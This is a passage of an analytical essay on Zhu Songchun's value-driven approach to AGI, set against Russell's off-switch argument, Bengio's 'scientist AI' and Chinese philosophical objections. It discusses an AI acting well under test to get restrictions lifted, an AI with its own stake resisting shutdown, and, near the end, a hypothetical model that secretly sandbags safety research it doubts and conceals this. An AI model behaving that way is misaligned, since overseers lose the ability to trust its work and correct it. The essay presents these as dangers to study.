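Here ΔVₜ is how much step t improved each of the seven values, w is the set of weights that make up the agent's personality, and τ is the whole course of action. Changing w turns an agent that likes tidiness and staying home into one that seeks thrills, without changing what it knows.

Suppose the agent is hungry and the room is a mess. A language model weighs the values and proposes goals, and a critic that works from the same rules checks whether another plan would gain more. A conventional planning program then finds the actions, or shows that the goal can't be reached. Zhang and colleagues use the planning program because language models often invent objects or break physical constraints when they plan, but they describe reasoning about trade-offs between values as the language model's strength.

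Zhu is not an author of either paper. He could point out that the researchers supplied the values in both cases, which supports his view that someone has to put values in. But the large model still does the deliberating, so the papers don't support the idea that value-driven AI is an alternative to large models.

### How the prediction has fared

Zhu has said since the winter of 2022–23 that language models will not lead naturally to AGI. In July 2026 he acknowledged that they had improved at conversation and using tools. But he told Xiaojing that without stable models of the world, causal reasoning, goals and values, their abilities would not generalise reliably in open environments, a part of his prediction that can be tested.

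This criticism of large models has not held up well so far. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, and models have improved a great deal since. ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few examples, is closer to Zhu's point. Its designer, François Chollet, wanted to test how well a system learns something new from very little data, the ability Zhu admires in the crow. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 75.7% on puzzles it had not seen. Someone else still sets the puzzles, though, so solving them is not the same as having goals of one's own.

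The planning failures that Zhang and colleagues guard against fit Zhu's argument better. A language model that sends an agent to a chair that isn't there lacks a stable model of the room. Researchers have also found that language models tend to favour their own answers when they judge responses.

Someone who believed Zhu would expect models to have trouble roughly here, in judging what is good. But both failings may come from a lack of skill, which would belong to U. Neither shows that the models have no ranking of outcomes, and a bias towards their own work is itself a kind of preference.

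### A contest over who defines AGI

BIGAI uses the argument to distinguish itself from the companies that build large models, saying that their AI is data-driven and its own is value-driven. In the March 2025 *Science* feature, which BIGAI republished, Zhu says that AGI differs from AI based on language models as a crow differs from a parrot. The feature is not independent reporting. According to a note at the end of the Chinese version, BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence "supported" the article, which is the usual wording for a feature that its subjects have paid for. The English version beside it has no such note.

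The feature opens with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a competitive chatbot for a reported sum of under $6 million, and presents this as good news for Zhu. But the chatbot is a large language model, the kind of system Zhu criticizes, so its success shows only that such models can be trained cheaply.

Zhu also sees the dispute as political. At a Peking University forum in January 2025, he told Yuan that the race for general AI was a struggle over confidence and over who controls the narrative. He said the American account presents data, computing power and chips as insurmountable barriers, which discourages other countries and draws their capital to the United States. He argued that China should instead build its own theory and practice of AI. In the same interview, Zhu counted the "massive data resources" of a large population among China's advantages, which is odd given that he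 advocates small data.

By July 2026 he had a fuller account of how a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington promoted AGI. According to the text of the speech, the United States needed a new strategic anchor as it turned from globalisation to "America first", and found it in AGI. Talk of a race then aligned the government's aims with technology companies' need for funding and investors' hopes, and attracted money from around the world. Zhu thinks Washington tolerates the resulting bubble because the data centres, power grids and talent will stay in America after it bursts, as fibre-optic cables did after the internet bubble. He considers warnings about dangerous AI part of the marketing.

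Chinese commentators call foreign control over technologies such as advanced chips a "chokehold" (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck"). Zhu told his audience in Shanghai that the real grip was above the neck, on thought. Xiao quotes his complaint that America proposes concepts while Chinese researchers explain them. One of Zhu's examples is his claim that in June 2026 the American government made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models. This fits the older meaning of "chokehold" better, because a country with excellent ideas of its own could still suffer from losing that access.

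Much of this may be true, and it would help explain why so much money has gone into large models. But it is not evidence that the models lack values or will stop improving. A similar suspicion applies to BIGAI, a state-backed institute with an interest in persuading officials that China needs a different route.

Xiaojing notes that both sides have interests as well as reasons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are still investing heavily in large models because they believe that better architectures, stronger reasoning and combining text with images and sound can still bring much progress. Leading Chinese companies tend to describe large models as the most efficient tool available and the best route to revenue, though not the end point.

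Tongtong is not yet a commercial success, and Xiaojing then asks whether Zhu's approach shows foresight or is an untested academic bet. For now it is mostly a bet. Zhu was early to insist that capable machines would need explicit values, and companies now write such values down, but they and some of his colleagues at BIGAI give them to large models. To show that the rest of his approach works, Zhu would need an agent that learns from small data, contains no large language model, and matches one on tasks that outsiders can check.

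## Whose values, and would such machines be safe

V can hold good or bad values, so it matters who chooses them and which ones they choose. Zhu's fullest answer is in the *People's Daily* essay, where he describes Tongtong's growth from "I" to "we". Tongtong first acted on its own values, then came to understand other people's, and finally formed collective ones. Zhu generalizes from this that communication, mutual trust, contracts and community-building allow a society to cooperate and share a culture.

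### What is Chinese about "we"

That rule is not specifically Chinese, since the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described moral growth in a similar order, from self-interest through other people's expectations to the rules of society. Zhu distinguishes Chinese values by their origin. He says Western values rest on religion, while China's grew out of thousands of years of secular life, in which people learned to extend to others the concern they have for themselves (推己及人).

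A Confucian might object that Zhu's levels, which run from oneself to other individuals to groups, give parents no special place. In Confucian ethics, concern begins in the family and weakens as it moves outward, and this partiality is right. Tongtong does live in a household of six, but Zhang and colleagues left tradition out of the values they chose for BIGAI's other household agent, which lives alone.

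Zhu also writes that modern China learned its science and technology (U) from the West but kept its own values (V), so the tension between the two civilisations today is a clash of values. Reformers in the late nineteenth century had a similar formula, "Chinese learning as the substance, Western learning for use". The translator Yan Fu objected that nobody had ever heard of an animal with the substance of an ox and the uses of a horse. Zhu's own framework supports Yan Fu's objection, because in it U and V shape each other as an agent develops. China's official ideology, Marxism, is also a set of values from Europe.

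A small test by Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, raises a further doubt. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, Xu (徐, 2025) posed to DeepSeek as an unmarried woman with her own home, a good income and a love of dogs and music, whose parents wanted her to marry soon. The chatbot advised her to put herself first, and added that her present arrangement was the right one if she woke up each day looking forward to life. Xu calls this a typically Western liberal answer because it left out any duty to raise children or continue the community. He blames the training text. He thinks that what the Chinese internet says about marriage mostly reflects the outlook of urban middle-class women, and that Confucian voices have almost disappeared from it.

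One prompt is weak evidence. But if Xu is right about the internet, many Chinese people no longer hold the values that Zhu says China kept, and their own values are Chinese too.

### Who sets the weights

Xu's imaginary woman also shows how values can conflict. She is happy single, her parents want a wedding, and a government worried about falling births would like her to have children. A CUV agent advising her would need a weight for each of these preferences. The three levels of V don't supply the weights, because they describe the order in which an agent acquires values, not how much each should count. An agent that put the group first would press her to marry, while one that put her first would answer as DeepSeek did. The equations work equally well with either choice, so the advice she gets depends on who sets the weights.

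Liu Xiaoli, a philosopher at Renmin University, made a related point at a forum described in the Berggruen Institute's *Is AI Mindless?* (2020). Liu argued that people have so many incompatible preferences that a machine with every human ethical code built in would be paralysed. Weights prevent the paralysis because they always produce an answer, but the parents and the daughter would still disagree about whether that answer was right.

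Xu compares two existing ways of handling such disagreements to two Chinese dynasties. The Qin ruled from the centre, as OpenAI does when it sets the rules for every user of ChatGPT. Central control makes the safeguards hard to remove but imposes one simplified set of values on everybody. The Zhou left much to local lords, much as DeepSeek lets people download its models and retrain them to suit local values or to remove the safeguards.

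Zhu proposes something in between. In the essay he calls for building respect for each country's "digital sovereignty" and native values into the underlying architecture of AI, and criticises unnamed countries for trying to monopolise technical standards. His concern is fair for a small country that would otherwise get its machines' values from California or Beijing. But his proposal combines Zhou rule among countries with what could easily be Qin rule inside each one, because the government would most likely be the one to declare its country's values. Zhu does not explain what a citizen who disagreed could do.

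He does invoke the Confucian phrase "harmony without uniformity" (和而不同) as a guide to relations between cultures. But Confucius was talking about individuals. He said the superior man gets along with others without merely agreeing with them, while the small man does the reverse. In that sense, the phrase protects the daughter's freedom to differ as well as the country's.

Zhu hopes that science can make these disputes less heated. His team has built a large social simulator, and he says it shows that the same evolutionary model produces Eastern and Western civilisations under different parameters. He thinks this would replace the question of who is right with the question of which conditions produce which values. But a simulator's results depend on the model its builders chose, and knowing why people hold a value doesn't settle whether to give it to a machine. Zhu's hope of dispelling myths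 of cultural superiority is also in some tension with his statement, in the same essay, that competition in AGI is ultimately competition between cultures.

### The cage, the blueprint and the golden rule

Zhu made part of his case for safety on a 2023 panel about AGI and alignment with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. SafeAI's *Distinctive Voices* announced the event, and the 2025 feature that BIGAI supported recounts part of the exchange. Russell asked how humans could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu replied that humans could gradually loosen the limits on an agent's abilities and range of values, much as engineers first confined robots to cages and then slowly gave them more freedom. He pointed out that self-driving cars already run on certain roads.

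The cars show why this can work, because the authorities could tighten the restrictions again when something went wrong. Tong Shijun (童世骏, 2026), in *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻*, cites an article by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt reporting that China stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles after driverless taxis blocked traffic in Wuhan in April 2026. But unlike a taxi, an agent with its own goals might have a reason to behave better during a test than afterwards, if it understood that good behaviour would get its restrictions lifted.

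The order in which Zhu expects values to develop raises another safety problem. If machines develop as Tongtong does, an agent that has only reached "I" cares only about itself, and concern for others comes later. This order is tolerable in toddlers because they are weak. In a machine, it is safe only if the machine's abilities never get ahead of its values, and abilities have so far been much easier to improve.

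Zhu's second safeguard is an explicit architecture. He says people will be better able to control an agent if they can represent how it thinks and understand how it works. He has unexpected support from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报*, reported on an essay in which Pachocki wrote that people grow modern AI more than they design it, and admitted that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and align such systems.

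A readable list of weighted values would be a real advantage over that, but it would not be enough, because an agent must also recognise when a value applies. Someone inspecting the list could see a high weight on "care for others" without learning whether the agent counts a sedated baby as contented. BIGAI's value-driven agents leave much of that judgement to language models, whose workings nobody can yet read.

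The case ends with a theory of other minds, which the feature links to the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. But understanding people is an ability that swindlers need as much as nurses do. The rule also assumes that both sides want similar things. A machine that didn't mind being switched off could sincerely apply the rule to people, with terrible results.

The Chinese version of the feature uses Confucius's negative form, "do not do to others what you would not want yourself" (己所不欲，勿施于人). This is more cautious because it permits less interference, but it has the same gap, since it still lets a machine do anything to others that it wouldn't mind having done to itself. The obvious remedy is to give machines wants like ours, as Peng and colleagues propose to do with the basic dimensions of value. Those wants may include a wish to go on existing, which is one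 of the worries of Zhu's critics.

### Three scouts and a commander

The main experiment on values from Zhu's group is a computer game, described in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022, with Zhu as last author). Each player commanded three robot scouts on a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts had to find a safe path to the far corner while pursuing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The researchers gave each player one of seven sets of weights for these goals. The scouts did not know the weights and started by assuming 25% for each goal.

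In each round every scout proposed a route, and the player accepted or rejected each one. The scouts treated the chance of acceptance as

P(accept) = e^(βθ·f₁) / (e^(βθ·f₁) + e^(βθ·f₀)),

where θ is the set of weights, f₁ describes how the four goals would fare with the proposed route, f₀ describes how they would fare without it, and β measures how reliably the player picks the better option. If a player kept accepting detours to inspect bombs, the scouts raised their estimate of how much bombs mattered. They also assumed that the player was trying to teach them, so they compared the answers they received with the other combinations the player could have given.

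The players were psychology students at two Californian universities. Of the 167 who passed the training, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers, which left 135, or 45 in each of three groups. One group saw only the proposals, another saw a one-sentence reason for each, and the third saw a fuller account of benefits and drawbacks.

Yuan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true weights was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Four goals make six pairs, so, ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts ordered about four and a half pairs correctly, compared with three by guessing. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.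 Full explanations helped the players work out what the scouts currently believed, while players who saw only proposals got no better at this during the game.

Explanations made no significant difference to trust. The researchers suggest this was partly because the scouts always reached their destination, so players had little to fear. That fits a later simulation in Bhat's *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), where alignment mattered for trust when the task was risky.

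The scouts learned from an average of about 18 rounds of yes-or-no answers, which is good evidence for Zhu's belief in small data. The result also supports his point about openness, since the machines learned more when they explained themselves. But it is weak evidence that value-driven machines are safe, because the players were cooperative and got their values from the researchers, and nobody had to choose between a parent and the state.

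More importantly, the scouts had no values of their own. Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) announced that the research "inserts the 'heart' for machines", but that heart consisted of the commander's values. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) contrasts this with its own set-up, in which the robot and the human each have a reward function. That is closer to Tongtong's position. Zhu needs a test that gives the scouts goals of their own and checks whether they still act on the commander's values. In BIGAI's later work with household robots, *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* by Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), the machines again learn people's preferences.

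### Warnings as marketing

Zhu takes the control of machines seriously but scorns warnings that they might wipe out humanity. In the text of his July 2026 speech, he says these warnings are to a considerable extent a marketing strategy that AI start-ups use to attract investors, by making their technology sound powerful and dangerous. His main example is Anthropic, which he says withheld its Mythos 5 model as too risky for the public, used the scarcity to draw in capital, and then moved towards a stock-market listing. He says people in the industry call this "Oppenheimer-style marketing". He does concede that safety and regulation matter.

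Some Americans say much the same. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might spontaneously catch fire and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison is fair, but if Ford did say this, the sensible response would be to inspect the trucks.

The marketing theory also doesn't explain everyone who gives the warning. More than 350 people signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. They included company heads, but also Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. Zhu himself co-wrote *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey that opens by warning that the risks from misalignment grow as systems become more capable. He expects large numbers of agents with autonomous awareness and value judgement to enter society,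 which gives him more reason than most to ask what happens if those agents' values are wrong.

### Machines with nothing of their own to gain

Russell's alternative starts from a criticism of how engineers usually build AI. In written testimony to the US Senate, Russell (2023) called this approach the "standard model", in which people build machines that achieve objectives, put the objectives in, and let the machines do the rest. If the objective is slightly wrong, a very capable machine will be very effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Russell would instead have machines pursue only human preferences and remain uncertain about what those are.

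Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the plan is worth 2 on average. If it waits and lets the owner decide, the average rises to 6, because the owner knows whether the plan is good and will stop it if it isn't.

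If the robot also has a stake of its own, worth b whenever the plan goes ahead, then acting without asking is worth 2 + b and waiting is worth 6 + 0.6b. Once b exceeds 10, the robot does better by not asking. A machine can have its own values without being disobedient, but each value that depends on getting its way weakens its reason to defer.

Zhu could answer that a machine with no values beyond its users' preferences has no grounds to object when those preferences are cruel. Russell's machine would not simply obey its user, since it would also count the preferences of the victim and of the baby on the floor. But it would then have to weigh one person's preferences against another's, which is Zhu's problem of the weights again. The scouts in the 2022 game are much closer to Russell's design than to Zhu's, because they start out uncertain of what the commander wants and pursue only that.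 *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already modelled a user who teaches and a robot that infers what the user leaves unstated, using a framework Russell helped to devise.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would go further and build AI without goals. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) summarises his account at Davos of "scientist AI", a system that makes honest predictions without favouring any outcome, as a scientific law does. In Zhu's terms, such a system would have U but not V.

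Bengio's predictor has no interest in the result, which for Zhu makes it less than a general intelligence, and it certainly couldn't look after anyone. People would also be tempted to attach it to something that acts. But Bengio sees it partly as a guardrail for other systems, and Zhu could use it that way. Its lack of interest in the result would make it well suited to assessing whether Tongtong was ready to leave the cage.

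### Machines with wants like ours

Chinese philosophers have raised some of the sharpest objections. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has warned in his essays on AI against giving machines human-like desires. On this view, people are a poor model because their desires cause much of the conflict between them. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song reports a related belief among Chinese philosophers that people will not create morally sound AI unless they first become more ethically reflective.

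Like Zhu, Tong draws on the classical Chinese idea of the heart. Mencius said that the eyes and ears do not think, so things lead them astray, whereas the heart's function is to think. Tong uses this idea to argue for human dignity. He concludes that only humans should ever have a genuine first-person standpoint, whereas Zhu wants a machine that can answer "why should I do this?" Tong thinks AI should be an assistant or at most a representative, never a master.

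The best reply to Zhao is that human desires include kindness, and that a machine with nothing in common with us might understand us badly. Designers could try to copy the concern for a child and leave out the pride, but Zhu's scheme makes this hard because it treats self-interest as the level from which the others grow.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, raised a similar worry. As TechSpot reported in December 2026, he called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous", arguing that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. He was criticizing Anthropic, and his objection does not apply to much of V, since an agent can value a calm baby without valuing itself. It does apply to the lowest level of V, because health, comfort and a full stomach are part of the agent's own welfare. Zhu could drop that level for machines that do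 not need it, but his account of how values develop would then be less human.

### A model with doubts of its own

Suppose a company asks a large language model to help with safety research that involves teaching other models to deceive. The model doubts that this is right, so it deliberately does the work badly and tells nobody. Refusing openly might have been justified, but instead the company mistakes the poor results for the model's best work. Both sides of the debate could cite such a case.

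This would be roughly the danger that Russell and Suleyman describe, in which a machine acts on its own view of right and wrong, against the people in charge, and hides it. It would also cast some doubt on Zhu's claim that large models have no motives. But it would support his argument for explicit values, because nobody had written the model's doubts down where an engineer could read them. A visible V might have revealed the conflict before the work suffered.

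It might not have prevented the concealment. An agent with an impeccable list of values could still decide that secret sabotage served those values best, unless honesty towards its overseers was high on the list. Zhu's golden rule doesn't clearly require that honesty, but the Confucian tradition he draws on does. When the disciple Zilu asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler, but to oppose him openly.
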